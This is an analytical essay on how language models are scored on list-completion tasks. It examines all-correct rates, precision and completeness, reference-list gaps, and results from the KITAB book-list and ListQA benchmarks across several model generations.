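The all-correct rate reaches its upper limit when every list is either all right or all wrong, and its lower limit when no two errors fall in the same list. For ten-item lists with 0.95 accuracy per item, the rate can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. The all-correct rate alone is therefore weak evidence of reliability per item.

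Real errors seem to cluster within lists. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an F1 of about 35 out of 100 in Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's test, where a typical reference list has four or five items. If it had got each item right independently with probability 0.35, it would have missed every item on about 12 percent of five-item lists ($0.65^5$), but 39 percent of its responses scored zero. Badly formatted lists account for some of these zeros, but the model's uneven knowledge across subjects is probably a large part of the explanation.

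Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their best agent had an average F1 of 81.9 but was fully correct on only 66.1 percent of questions. It got no items right on another 10 percent, so the remaining 24 percent, which were partly right, must have had an average F1 of about 66. Some of the benchmark's questions have a single answer and can't be scored as partly right, so scores on the list questions alone are less concentrated at the two extremes than in these figures.

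### More chances to fail, or worse at each item

Average completeness has no such built-in decline. If item $i$ of the answer set appears in the response with probability $p_i$, then

$$E[\text{completeness}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

This holds whether or not the errors are correlated. If every $p_i$ is 0.95, expected completeness is 0.95 for a list of three or thirty. The same applies to precision, which is an average over the items the model gives. So if all-correct scores fall with length while average scores stay level, the drop is due to the model having more chances to fail. If the averages fall too, the model is also doing worse on individual items.

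Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared questions with exactly three items in the reference list to questions with four or more. Every model had a higher F1 score on the three-item questions, but typically by only 1 to 3 points, and scores were fairly stable from four items to eight. This fits the view that strict scores fall on longer lists mainly because the chances of getting each item right are multiplied together. However, the comparison did not control for other ways in which questions with long answers may differ, and eight items is not a very long list.

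Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for prose biographies of 183 people, changing only the requested length, and checked each factual statement against Wikipedia and Google. As the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, the share of correct statements fell from 94.5 to 90.5 percent. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

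These are averages, so the model did get slightly less accurate at each statement. Zhao and colleagues first tested whether early mistakes caused later ones. They made the opening sentence of each biography false and let GPT-4o continue. The rest of the text was 91.2 percent correct, against 90.8 percent after the original opening. They conclude that the main cause of the decline is what they call facts exhaustion, in which the model runs out of the facts it recalls most reliably and moves on to ones it recalls less reliably. In support of this, accuracy dropped more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several.

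Multiplying accuracy across many statements has a much larger effect than this four-point decline. The biographies with unaltered openings contained about 60 statements after the first sentence. If each had a 90.8 percent chance of being right and errors were independent, the chance that all 60 were right would be about 0.3 percent. Zhao and colleagues found little correlation between neighboring statements, about 0.1 for adjacent ones and close to zero beyond that. But they measured errors relative to each biography's own average, which removes any difference between famous and obscure people, so errors could still cluster by subject.

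Facts exhaustion probably matters more for lists than for biographies. The writer of a short biography can keep to well-known facts, but a list question fixes the set of correct answers, and the obscure ones count as much as the famous ones.

Zhang and colleagues report a clear case of agents getting worse at finding each item. They varied the size of the document collection but kept the share of relevant documents roughly constant, which by arithmetic alone should not lower average recall. As the collection grew from 10 to 100 percent of its full size, average recall fell from 80 to 48 percent for one OpenAI agent and from 84 to 53 percent for another. Claude Opus 5.5, whose runs covered far more of the text, fell only from 84 to 81 percent.

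Precision can also drop without any change in skill when right items become rarer. Suppose a model accepts 95 percent of right candidates and 5 percent of wrong ones. If half the candidates are right, its precision is 0.95. If only 50 out of 1,000 are right, it accepts on average 47.5 of those and 47.5 of the 950 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.50. Constrainedness, as defined earlier, has risen from 0.5 to 0.95.

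This complicates a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The agents reached F1 scores of 93 to 94 on samples of 100 documents, half of them relevant, but the best agent reached 64.4 on collections in which about 5 percent of documents were relevant. Zhang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that searching is much harder than judging documents, and the evidence is good for recall. But they acknowledge that the lower share of relevant documents can explain much of the fall in precision, and that part of the gap would appear even if an agent read every document with the same care.

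### When the reference list has gaps

All of these scores treat the reference list as the true answer set. If the list omits a correct item and a model includes it, the model loses points.

Abdin and colleagues built their reference lists mainly from Open Library, an online book catalog. To estimate how often gaps in the catalog affected the scores, they took 200 queries each for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and searched the web for titles that their program had marked as not by the author named in the query. At least one of those titles was by that author in 5 percent of GPT-4's queries and 6 percent of GPT-3.5's. The share of individual titles wrongly marked is smaller, because one such title is enough for a query to count.

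That check could only find books that a model had named, so it missed books absent from both the response and the catalog, as well as entries that should not have been on the list. The data for García Márquez include "Harvard Diss Romance Set (1942)" and list *One Hundred Years of Solitude* under two titles. They also date *Autumn of the Patriarch* to 2008, so a model that correctly placed it in the 1970s would have lost a point.

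Gaps in the reference list lower measured precision more than measured completeness. Suppose the list contains a share $c$ of the true answer set, and the gaps fall at random. Then only a share $c$ of the model's correct items get credit, so measured precision is $c$ times true precision. Measured completeness stays the same because the number of credited items and the length of the reference list shrink by the same factor. If a tenth of the answer set is missing from the list, a perfect response would have a measured precision of 0.9 and a measured completeness of 1.

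*Message Passing for Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about LC-QuAD, a benchmark of questions over a database. One question is how many royals are buried in Rome. The stored answer includes Augustus but not Margherita of Savoy, because the database lists her burial place as the Pantheon, which it stores separately from Rome. The paper concludes that LC-QuAD's answers can serve as a starting point for estimating recall but do not reliably measure precision.

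However, gaps in catalogs are rarely random. Catalogs and models both tend to omit obscure items, so measured completeness is probably too high as well.

Gaps in the answer key can also affect rankings. Zhang and colleagues, whose labels come from older datasets with known errors, argue that the ranking of agents by precision should hold because all agents are scored against the same key. This is true only if gaps lower every agent's score at the same rate, and an agent that finds more valid items missing from the key loses more points. *QAMPARI* (2022), a benchmark of questions with many answers, describes its reference lists as incomplete. It adds a set with more complete answers and reports that this set ranks models more accurately, which suggests that gaps had distorted the original ranking. The extended set still omits some correct answers.

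Errors in the reference lists affect all-correct scores most, because the $p^n$ rule applies to those lists too. If benchmark makers record each item correctly with probability 0.99, only about 90 percent of their ten-item lists will be free of errors, and a perfect model will fail the rest. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran point out that every extra item is also one more thing that can go out of date, and they limit this by putting explicit date ranges in their questions.

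### Why proving completeness is expensive

A grader can show that an item belongs on a list $L$ by checking that item, but to show that $L$ is complete, the grader must check everything in the domain $D$ that is not in $L$ and then consider whether the record of $D$ is itself complete.

Zhang and colleagues programmed a cheap model, GPT-6-Luna, to read every document in their collections. This used 1.6 times as many tokens as the collections contain and cost $29, compared with $317 for Claude Opus 5.5. Luna still found only 81 percent of the relevant documents, about the same as Opus, because it misjudged some that it read. So reading every document may be necessary to establish that a list is complete, but it isn't enough.

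People also miss items when they compile lists. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's annotators wrote each reference list from a single Wikipedia table, and a second person checked it. The checkers found missing items in roughly one in twenty lists, although the annotators had the whole table in front of them. A later audit of 481 finished questions found errors in only 1.7 percent. But the auditors used the same tables, so that figure measures only how accurately the lists copy Wikipedia. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran say they did not check against other sources whether the tables were complete.

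For questions about the open web, Gupta and colleagues had three reviewers research each answer without seeing the question writer's answer. They then compared the results with that answer, resolved disagreements, and discarded ambiguous questions. Independent searches are better than having someone read over a finished list, where gaps are easy to overlook. But reviewers who rely on the same incomplete website will still miss the same items.

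A question can avoid much of the problem by naming its source. Gupta and colleagues ask for small countries with high vaccination rates, specify World Bank data from 2023, and exclude countries without a figure for that year. A checker can then confirm that a list is complete by going through one dataset. This works well for an agent that can look the data up. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran chose not to tie their questions to particular websites, because doing so in a closed-book test would measure whether a model had learned a particular site. They therefore accept some uncertainty about whether their lists are complete.

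## Book lists: separating recall from filtering

Abdin and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's main models in 2023, on the KITAB questions with and without a list of the author's books in the prompt, to separate failures of recall from failures of filtering.

### The authors and the queries

Abdin and colleagues drew 20,000 writers at random from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They kept those born in 1850 or later with between 10 and 300 works, and dropped anyone with fewer than five books in Open Library. That left 599 authors. They added 12 famous authors from five continents, mainly to check the quality of the data, for a total of 611.

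Each query names an author and adds one or two further constraints on the books, of three kinds:

- Lexical constraints concern the wording of the title: its first letter, its last letter or its number of words.
- Date constraints give a range of years, usually five, in which the book first appeared.
- Named-entity constraints require the title to contain, or not to contain, the name of a person or a city.

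There are 8,239 queries with one book constraint and 4,750 with two, for a total of 12,989. Each query also includes the author as a condition, so even the simpler ones have two conditions.

The average constrainedness is 0.67 with one book constraint and 0.87 with two. For an author with 30 books, that means about ten right answers with one constraint and four with two. Individual constraints vary widely, from "no city name in the title", which rules out only 8 percent of an author's books, to a required first letter, which rules out 90 percent. About 8 percent of the queries with one book constraint have no right answer, for example because none of the author's titles starts with the required letter.

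### Five ways of asking

| Condition | What the model has to do | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| All books | List everything by the author | Recall of titles |
| No context | List the books that meet the constraints, from memory | Recall and filtering together |
| Self-made context | Write a list of all the author's books, then select from it | Whether a first draft helps |
| Full context | Select from KITAB's own list of the author's books, with dates | Filtering |
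| Single item | Decide whether one given title qualifies | Checking, without a long list |

The prompt in every condition except all-books requires a reason of one or two sentences before each title, which gives the model a chance to work out whether a book qualifies before naming it. For the single-item condition, Abdin and colleagues paired each of 200 queries with one book that qualified and one that did not.

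### GPT-4's results in 2023

The table gives GPT-4's average scores in percent. Abdin and colleagues tested self-made context only on queries with one book constraint.

| Score | One constraint, no context | One, self-made context | One, full context | Two, no context | Two, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 26 | 33 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Satisfying | 51 | 49 | 78 | 34 | 54 |
| Unsatisfying | 24 | 19 | 21 | 35 | 46 |
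| Completeness | 24 | 26 | 70 | 12 | 52 |
| All-correct | 8 | 8 | 31 | 6 | 19 |

When GPT-4 answered from memory, about half the books it listed were right, and it found about a quarter of the books it should have. When the prompt included the author's full list of books, GPT-4 stopped listing books by other authors, and the share of correct books it found almost tripled. Most of the books it missed when answering from memory were therefore ones it failed to recall. But even with the full list, it missed 30 percent of the correct books, and fewer than a third of its lists were perfect.

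Abdin and colleagues go further in their abstract, writing that context "is not helpful for satisfying constraints". This seems too strong, since the satisfying share rose from 51 to 78 percent, but much of that rise comes from the irrelevant titles disappearing. Among the books that really were by the author, roughly 68 percent met the constraint without context (51 out of 75) and 79 percent with it. With two book constraints, the figures are about 49 and 54 percent. These are ratios of averages and would differ somewhat if calculated query by query. So the list helped GPT-4 only a little in choosing among an author's books.

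Two of the paper's examples show filtering fail in each condition. Asked to list from memory books by the Irish writer Michael Scott with four-word titles, GPT-4 named five novels from his series about the alchemist Nicholas Flamel. All five are his, but none has a title of the right length, even with the one-word leeway KITAB's scoring allows. Open Library lists 17 of his titles that would have counted.

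In the other example, GPT-4 had to find the titles ending in the letter "a" in a list of 31 entries for Gabriel García Márquez. A person could do this without knowing who García Márquez was. The right answers were *Love in the Time of Cholera* and *The Fragrance of Guava*, but GPT-4 gave *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons*. Both are on the list, so the irrelevant share is zero, but precision and completeness are also zero.

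Part of the gap between the conditions may come from response length, which Abdin and colleagues capped at 400 tokens without context and 1,000 with full context. If a title and its reason take about 40 tokens, a closed-book response has room for ten books. An author of 30 books has about 28 without a city name in the title, so a complete list of those would not fit. GPT-4 answered none of these queries perfectly from memory and 26 percent of them perfectly with full context. But the cap can't explain the results for first letters, where the same author would have about three right answers, few enough to fit. GPT-4 found 29 percent of the right answers from memory and 83 percent with full context.

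GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 on most scores. With one book constraint, 44 percent of its closed-book titles were correct, and its completeness was 16 percent. The exception was irrelevant titles, which made up 20 percent of its lists and 26 percent of GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 more often listed real books by the author that did not meet the constraint.

### Checking one title and checking thirty

When Abdin and colleagues showed GPT-4 a single title, it judged correctly 80 percent of the time whether the title ended in the required letter. When they had it choose from a full list, only 31 percent of the titles it picked ended in that letter. They conclude that letters and dates are easier to check one title at a time, while names are easier to check in a list.

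The two percentages aren't directly comparable, however. Half of the titles in the single-item test qualify, while only about 11 percent of an author's titles end in a given letter. Suppose a model judges any title correctly with probability $a$, whether or not the title qualifies. On a list with constrainedness $\kappa$, its precision should be about

$$\frac{a(1-\kappa)}{a(1-\kappa) + (1-a)\kappa}$$

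For last letters, $a = 0.80$ and $\kappa = 0.89$, which gives 0.33. GPT-4's actual precision was 0.31, so it could have been as accurate on each title in the list as on single titles. The table repeats the calculation for the other constraints except word counts, because the leeway of one word applies only to lists.

| Constraint | Accuracy on one title | Precision this implies for a list | Actual precision | Actual completeness |
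|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Last letter | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Publication years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Person's name | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| No person's name | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| City name | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| No city name | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Under the same assumption, completeness should equal accuracy on single titles, because the model would accept each correct book with probability $a$. For last letters, completeness was 0.46 instead of the expected 0.80, so GPT-4 missed titles in a list that it would probably have accepted one at a time. Dates give the clearest evidence that lists are harder. GPT-4 made no date mistakes with single titles, but when given a list, it picked some books from the wrong years and missed 12 percent of the books from the right years.

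The calculation clearly fails for titles that contain a name, probably because GPT-4's errors were mostly wrong "no" answers. A model that almost always answers "no" would be right about half the time on a balanced test, but the few titles it did accept could nearly all be correct. The samples were also small, with about 20 queries each for people's names and city names.

In August 2026, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reported a similar gap in newer models that write answer keys and grading rubrics for other systems. The models were good at judging whether a given answer was acceptable, and they could state the rule for acceptable answers almost perfectly. But they could not reliably list all the acceptable answers in one pass, and their main mistake was leaving out valid ones. In a collection of answer keys from real use, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions by ten to one. These results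 apply to a single pass by a single model, and more elaborate procedures do better.

### Lists that a model makes for itself

GPT-4 did much better with a list of the author's books, so it might also do better if it wrote that list first. In the self-made condition, the model lists all the author's books and then selects from them. It can draw only on what is already in its weights, but writing the list might bring up titles that a direct question would miss.

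GPT-4's completeness rose only slightly, from 24 to 26 percent, while its share of irrelevant titles rose from 26 to 33 percent. In its drafts, 42 percent of the titles were not by the author. The selection step removed some of these but couldn't remove them all, because the model checked titles against the constraint without rechecking who wrote them. An invented title passes if it starts with the right letter. GPT-3.5 did even worse, with irrelevant titles making up 47 percent of its drafts and 44 percent of its final lists, compared with 20 percent when it answered directly.

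A false title in a draft also makes more of the same kind likely, because a language model generates each new title partly based on those it has already written. Russell Humke Fitzgibbon wrote about Latin American politics, and one of his books starts with "v", *Visual Outline of Latin American History*. When Abdin and colleagues asked GPT-4 for it, the draft began with "Vatican and the Kremlin" and "Vatican in World Politics", which start with "v" but are not by Fitzgibbon. GPT-4 then added four titles about the Catholic Church and the regimes in Austria, Italy, Portugal and Spain, none of which were by Fitzgibbon or started with "v".

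Johnston McCulley, who created Zorro, also wrote stories about a character called the Crimson Clown. When GPT-4 was asked for books by McCulley with a person's name in the title, it gave three real titles and then a long run of invented ones, which went from "Crimson Clowns Return" to "Crimson Clowns Zestfulness" and eventually to strings that aren't words.

The prompt may be partly responsible for the errors in the Fitzgibbon list. It states the constraint before asking for all the author's books, so the letter "v" is already in the model's context when it starts the draft. Asking for the books first and revealing the constraint afterwards would prevent this, but it probably wouldn't prevent most of the invention. Abdin and colleagues found that models also name more irrelevant books when asked for an author's complete works with no constraint. They suggest that a request with only an author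 may in effect be highly constrained, because the model has to pick that author's books from all the books it knows. The facts exhaustion that Zhao and colleagues found in long biographies could also explain this result, since a request for everything takes the model past the titles it knows well.

Writing a draft first doesn't make every newer model list more irrelevant titles. *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran KITAB on nine language models. Drafting raised completeness for all nine, and most for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 9.8 to 17.6 percent. It also raised the share of irrelevant titles for six of them, but that share fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, the larger of which went from 24.5 to 21.5 percent. It isn't clear why these three were different. Some of the gain in completeness may come from a higher token limit, since the original KITAB test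 allowed 3,000 tokens for this condition and 400 for a direct answer.

### Well-known and obscure authors

Abdin and colleagues measured how well known an author is by counting sitelinks, the links from an author's Wikidata entry to pages about them on Wikipedia and related sites. They used this count as a proxy for how often the author appears in the training data, which OpenAI has not published.

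For authors with up to about 10 sitelinks, GPT-4 listed many books that were written by someone else or did not exist. Above that level, the share of such books dropped sharply and then stayed flat, so it was no lower for famous authors than for moderately well-known ones. Abdin and colleagues call this a phase transition. They conjecture that a model starts to store an author's books only after the author has appeared a certain number of times in its training data, but the experiment doesn't test this.

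GPT-4's other scores (precision, completeness and all-correct rate) showed no clear gain as authors became better known. A model can evidently attribute books to the right author but still leave others out or get dates wrong. Well-known authors may also have longer and messier bibliographies, which would lower the scores.

Balachandran and colleagues found the same sharp change within the first 20 sitelinks in all nine models, and completeness also rose over that range. The models differed most on the least-known authors. GPT-4o and the Claude models named the fewest irrelevant books for those authors, while Llama 3.1 405B's rate of irrelevant books was about five points higher than GPT-4o's. A test limited to famous authors would have missed most of this difference.

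Open Library could exaggerate the effect if it has more gaps for obscure authors, because more of their real books would then count as irrelevant when a model names them. The hand check of the scoring found a wrongly marked title in about one query in twenty, so such errors are probably a small part of the total. They would matter more if they mostly involved authors with few sitelinks.

### Later models on the same test

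The next table follows KITAB from 2023 to 2025, on queries with one book constraint. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Year of test | Precision, no context | Completeness, no context | Precision, full context | Completeness, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 51 | 24 | 78 | 70 |
| GPT-4 1106 Preview | 2024 | 47.0 | 23.3 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 53.7 | 20.3 | 84.7 | 69.2 |
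| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 55.3 | 20.6 | 87.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 54.9 | 16.8 | 89.1 | 67.8 |
| Phi-4 | 2025 | 19.3 | 8.2 | 88.5 | 68.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | 23.2 | 4.9 | 93.8 | 74.8 |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 37.9 | 4.2 | 94.0 | 76.1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest closed-book precision of the nine models in the 2024 test, at 55.3 percent. Every model named an author's books wrongly at least a fifth of the time and found less than a quarter of the right books from memory.

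When models were given the full list, the best precision rose from 78 percent in 2023 to 89 percent in 2024, but completeness didn't change. The newer models had become better at leaving out wrong books but not at including all the right ones. Without the list, GPT-4o was similarly more precise but less complete than GPT-4 1106 Preview. When Balachandran and colleagues compared the two query by query, GPT-4o's completeness was at least ten points worse on 20.1 percent of queries and at least ten points better on only 11.5 percent. Its precision was at least ten points better on 26.4 percent of queries and at least ten points worse on 17.0 percent.

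Random variation is unlikely to explain these differences, because scores over the whole set of queries differed by less than half a point between two runs. Several of the models did give different lists when Balachandran and colleagues repeated the same query, even on the setting meant to minimize randomness.

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides the 2025 figures, from tests of models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best filtering scores in the table, with 94.0 percent precision and 76.1 percent completeness when it had the list. Without the list, it found 4.2 percent of the right books, about a fifth of what GPT-4o found, and its precision was 37.9 percent against GPT-4o's 53.7. A single score for book questions would have hidden that o3-mini was better than GPT-4o at filtering a list but much worse at recalling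 books from memory.

The Phi models come closer to a controlled comparison. Phi-4 is a small Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Microsoft produced Phi-4-reasoning by training it further on worked solutions written by o3-mini, favoring problems with many steps over those that mainly test factual recall. When the model was given the list, this training raised precision by about five points and completeness by nearly seven. When it worked from memory, precision rose by about four points, but completeness fell from 8.2 to 4.9 percent. The reasoning training evidently helped the model check titles, but it could not supply titles the model had never learned. The drop in completeness could mean that the model became more selective about which titles it gave. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions ran with different randomness settings.

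### Why a second constraint can produce more perfect lists

When Balachandran and colleagues added a second book constraint in the 2024 test, every model's closed-book precision and completeness fell, yet all nine models gave perfect lists more often. The arrows in the table run from one book constraint to two.

| Model | Precision, no context | All-correct, no context | All-correct, full context |
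|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.7 → 40.7 | 3.6 → 8.5 | 31.4 → 27.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3 → 41.5 | 3.6 → 7.8 | 38.0 → 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.9 → 43.5 | 3.3 → 8.4 | 39.6 → 30.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.3 → 29.4 | 1.2 → 1.6 | 30.4 → 24.4 |

The likely reason is that a second constraint leaves fewer right answers. Take the author with 30 books again, ten of which meet the first constraint and four of which meet both. Suppose a model includes each right book with probability 0.5 under one constraint and 0.4 under two, independently of the others. The chance that it includes them all is $0.5^{10}$, or 0.1 percent, under one constraint and $0.4^4$, or 2.6 percent, under two. With the second constraint, the model is less likely to include any given right book but about 26 times as likely to include them all. This calculation ignores wrong books, which would make a fully correct list less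 likely in both cases.

This reasoning also explains why the all-correct rate fell when the models had the full list. They have to judge every title on the list, so a smaller answer set doesn't reduce their work, and the second constraint adds to it.

GPT-4's 2023 results by constraint also fit this pattern. When answering from memory, it gave no perfect lists for word counts, titles without a person's name or titles without a city name, all of which tend to have long answers. It gave perfect lists 11 percent of the time for first letters and for dates.

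This explanation is still an inference. Testing it would require comparing queries with the same number of answers but different numbers of constraints. The kinds of constraints also differ: about 6 percent of queries with one book constraint include a last-letter constraint, compared with 38 percent of those with two. Some of the fall in precision therefore comes from a harder kind of constraint rather than from having two at once.

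GPT-4's all-correct rate in 2023 instead fell from 8 percent with one book constraint to 6 percent with two. Queries with no right answer may explain the drop. They make up 8 percent of the queries with one book constraint but less than 1 percent of those with two, and a model can get them right by returning nothing. GPT-4 gave perfect answers to 31 percent of the queries asking for a city name in the title, with or without the list, and many authors probably have no such title. Those queries make up 7 percent of the set but contributed more than a quarter of GPT-4's perfect answers. Without them, its rate with one book constraint would have been about 6 percent, the same as with two.

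### Letters, catalogs and superseded models

Few people want to know which of an author's titles end in "a". Abdin and colleagues chose such constraints because a program can check them exactly and generate any number of them. Constraints on letters and word counts make up a third of the queries with one book constraint. They lower the scores with full context, partly because the last letter of a title is hard to handle for a model that writes from left to right. People do ask about dates, and on date constraints in 2023, GPT-4 with the catalog reached 90 percent precision, 88 percent completeness and 53 percent perfect lists. The headline figure of 31 percent therefore makes filtering look harder than it is for ordinary requests.

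This objection doesn't apply to the closed-book results, where more natural questions would not have fixed GPT-4's poor performance. When it answered date queries from memory, it had 46 percent precision, 31 percent completeness and 11 percent perfect lists, close to its average over all constraints.

The catalog errors described earlier affect other authors too. McCulley's reference list includes *The Companions of Jehu*, a novel by Alexandre Dumas. It omits *The Crimson Clown*, one of the three titles that Abdin and colleagues accept as McCulley's in GPT-4's draft, so the program would have marked that title irrelevant. These errors matter less with full context, because the model is given the same dates and titles that the scoring program uses.

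All the queries also concern books with English titles, by authors with at least five such books in one catalog. The web covers books better than many other subjects, which could make these lists easier than most. But the books of a writer with dozens of reissues and retitled editions are harder to list cleanly than, say, the countries that border Germany. ListQA covers a wider range of subjects. The KITAB data have been public since 2023, so later models may have seen them in training. Abdin and colleagues published their collection method so that others could build a new version with different authors.

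Newer models have replaced all of those in the tables, and published KITAB scores for 2026 models are hard to find. The closest recent evidence on recall comes from *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested models closed-book on obscure facts for which sources give several different answers. The three strongest models, Kimi-K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, gave at least one verified answer to more than 97 percent of the questions, but gave all the verified answers to only 50 to 52 percent. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave the complete set 5.5 percent of the time on average.

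## Recalling a whole set from memory

ListQA extends closed-book testing to subjects other than books and to more recent models. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran released it in October 2026. Forty-four annotators wrote its 9,045 questions from 3,765 Wikipedia tables on sports, entertainment, politics, film, food, travel, lifestyle and places of interest.

Some questions ask for a flat list of names. One asks which Bruno Mars songs earned a nomination for MTV's Best Choreography award between 2010 and 2024 with Mars as both performer and choreographer. The answer is "The Lazy Song", "Treasure" and "Finesse (Remix)". Other questions also ask for details about each item. One asks which awards the stunts in *John Wick: Chapter 4* were nominated for, with the recipient and result for each. Based on the reported averages, about 59 percent of the questions ask for flat lists.

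The annotators could write lists of 3 to 10 items, but the longest in the finished set has 8, and the average is 4.7. They favored the years 2017 to 2024 because models' training data usually contains less text about recent events.

### Scores from memory

The table gives closed-book F1 scores out of 100 for six of the 34 models.

| Model | Extended reasoning | All questions | Flat lists | Lists with details |
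|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 36.5 | 44.5 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 34.6 | 43.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 37.9 | 46.2 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Off | 27.0 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | On | 36.2 | 45.0 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 16.0 | 22.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | On | 18.7 | 25.3 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | On | 56.4 | 63.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 60.7 | 67.7 | 50.3 |

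Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 was the best of 31 models, and 16 of them scored below 20.

Bad formatting doesn't explain the low scores on flat lists. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also searched each response for the exact text of every correct item, regardless of how the model had laid out its answer. For Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning, this search found 38.9 percent of the items on flat lists. Most of the others were missing from the response, though the model had worded some of them differently.

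Scores on lists with details are much lower partly because an item gets credit only if all its details are right. When the same text search counted each name and detail separately, it found 42.1 percent of them in Claude's responses, although the F1 score was 22.4. The search is lenient, since it counts a detail such as "Won" wherever it appears in a response. Even so, the model seems to have recalled many names and details without being able to combine them into complete entries.

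About 15 percent of the questions also ask for a particular order, which the scores above ignore. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 fell from 55.5 to 43.1 when an item also had to be in the right position to count. GPT-5.4 mini named the first five jersey numbers the Houston Rockets retired, but put only one in the right position.

### What reasoning adds

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested eight models with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised every model's score, by between 2.7 and 9.2 points. The Gemini 3 models don't run without reasoning, so its effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 60.7 can't be measured this way. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 16 points higher than every other model. That lead is larger than any of the measured gains from reasoning, so both models probably also have more of the relevant facts in their weights or better access to them.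 Gemini 3.1 Pro ran on a low reasoning setting, and among the four models whose reasoning could be counted separately, it wrote the fewest tokens and scored highest.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran argue that reasoning mainly helps a model organize what it already knows, because most models gained more points on flat lists than on lists with details. Their argument depends on measuring gains in points. Relative to their starting scores, all eight models gained more on lists with details. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, improved by 28 percent on flat lists and by 55 percent on lists with details. These scores are therefore weak evidence that reasoning helps less when a question demands more facts.

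### Dates, subjects and places

Seventy percent of the questions specify a range of years. Every model did better on the remaining 30 percent, which concern settled historical facts. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that training text repeats such facts more often. But a range of years also adds a constraint to check, and many of the ranges are recent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

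Every model in the breakdown by subject scored highest on travel and lowest on lifestyle. By region, models did best on South and North America and worst on Africa and Asia, though the South American result rests on only about 180 questions. All the questions are in English, and local facts often appear mainly in local languages, so a low score for a region could reflect a lack of English text about it.

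About 78 percent of the questions concern the United States, so the overall scores mostly measure performance on American subjects. They probably overstate how well the same models would do on questions spread more evenly across countries.

### Giving the model the source page

To measure how much of the failure comes from missing facts, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the Wikipedia page behind each question and told them to answer only from that page. They had a matching page for 98 percent of the questions.

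| Model | From memory | With the source page | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 | 50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.0 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.4 | 70.6 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 | 34.3 |

Given the page, all nine models gained between 34 and 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6 was 65.4 points short of a perfect score from memory, and having the page made up about three quarters of that shortfall. The difference between its scores on flat lists and on lists with details shrank from 20.6 points to 3.2, so the details had been hard to remember rather than to arrange. Gemma 4 31B trailed GPT-5.4 mini by 11 points from memory but beat it by almost 5 with the page. Ministral 3 3B, a very small model, still failed on most questions, so it also had trouble finding and combining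 facts in front of it.

The result is good evidence that the larger models can select the right rows and present them properly once they have the facts. But the page's table, like the book lists in KITAB's prompts, also gives them the candidates and shows them where to stop. The annotator wrote the reference list from that table. If the table omits a valid item, a model answering from memory can lose points for naming it, while a model reading the page will usually leave it out as well.

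The experiment also can't distinguish a fact the model never learned from one stored in its weights that it failed to recall. In both cases, the model omits the item when answering from memory and includes it when given the page.

### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these two possibilities for single facts. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each in two ways:

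- A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the answer. The model can either continue the text or answer a question placed at the end of it, and one success is enough.
- A fact counts as known if the model can answer four separate questions about it without the passage. Two run in the same direction as the original text and two run in reverse.

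For each question, they took eight responses and required more than half of the gradable ones to be right.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The gap between encoding and recall was wider for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed pages and could directly recall 84.6 percent of those it had encoded. For the least-viewed pages, it had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts and could directly recall 63.3 percent of those.

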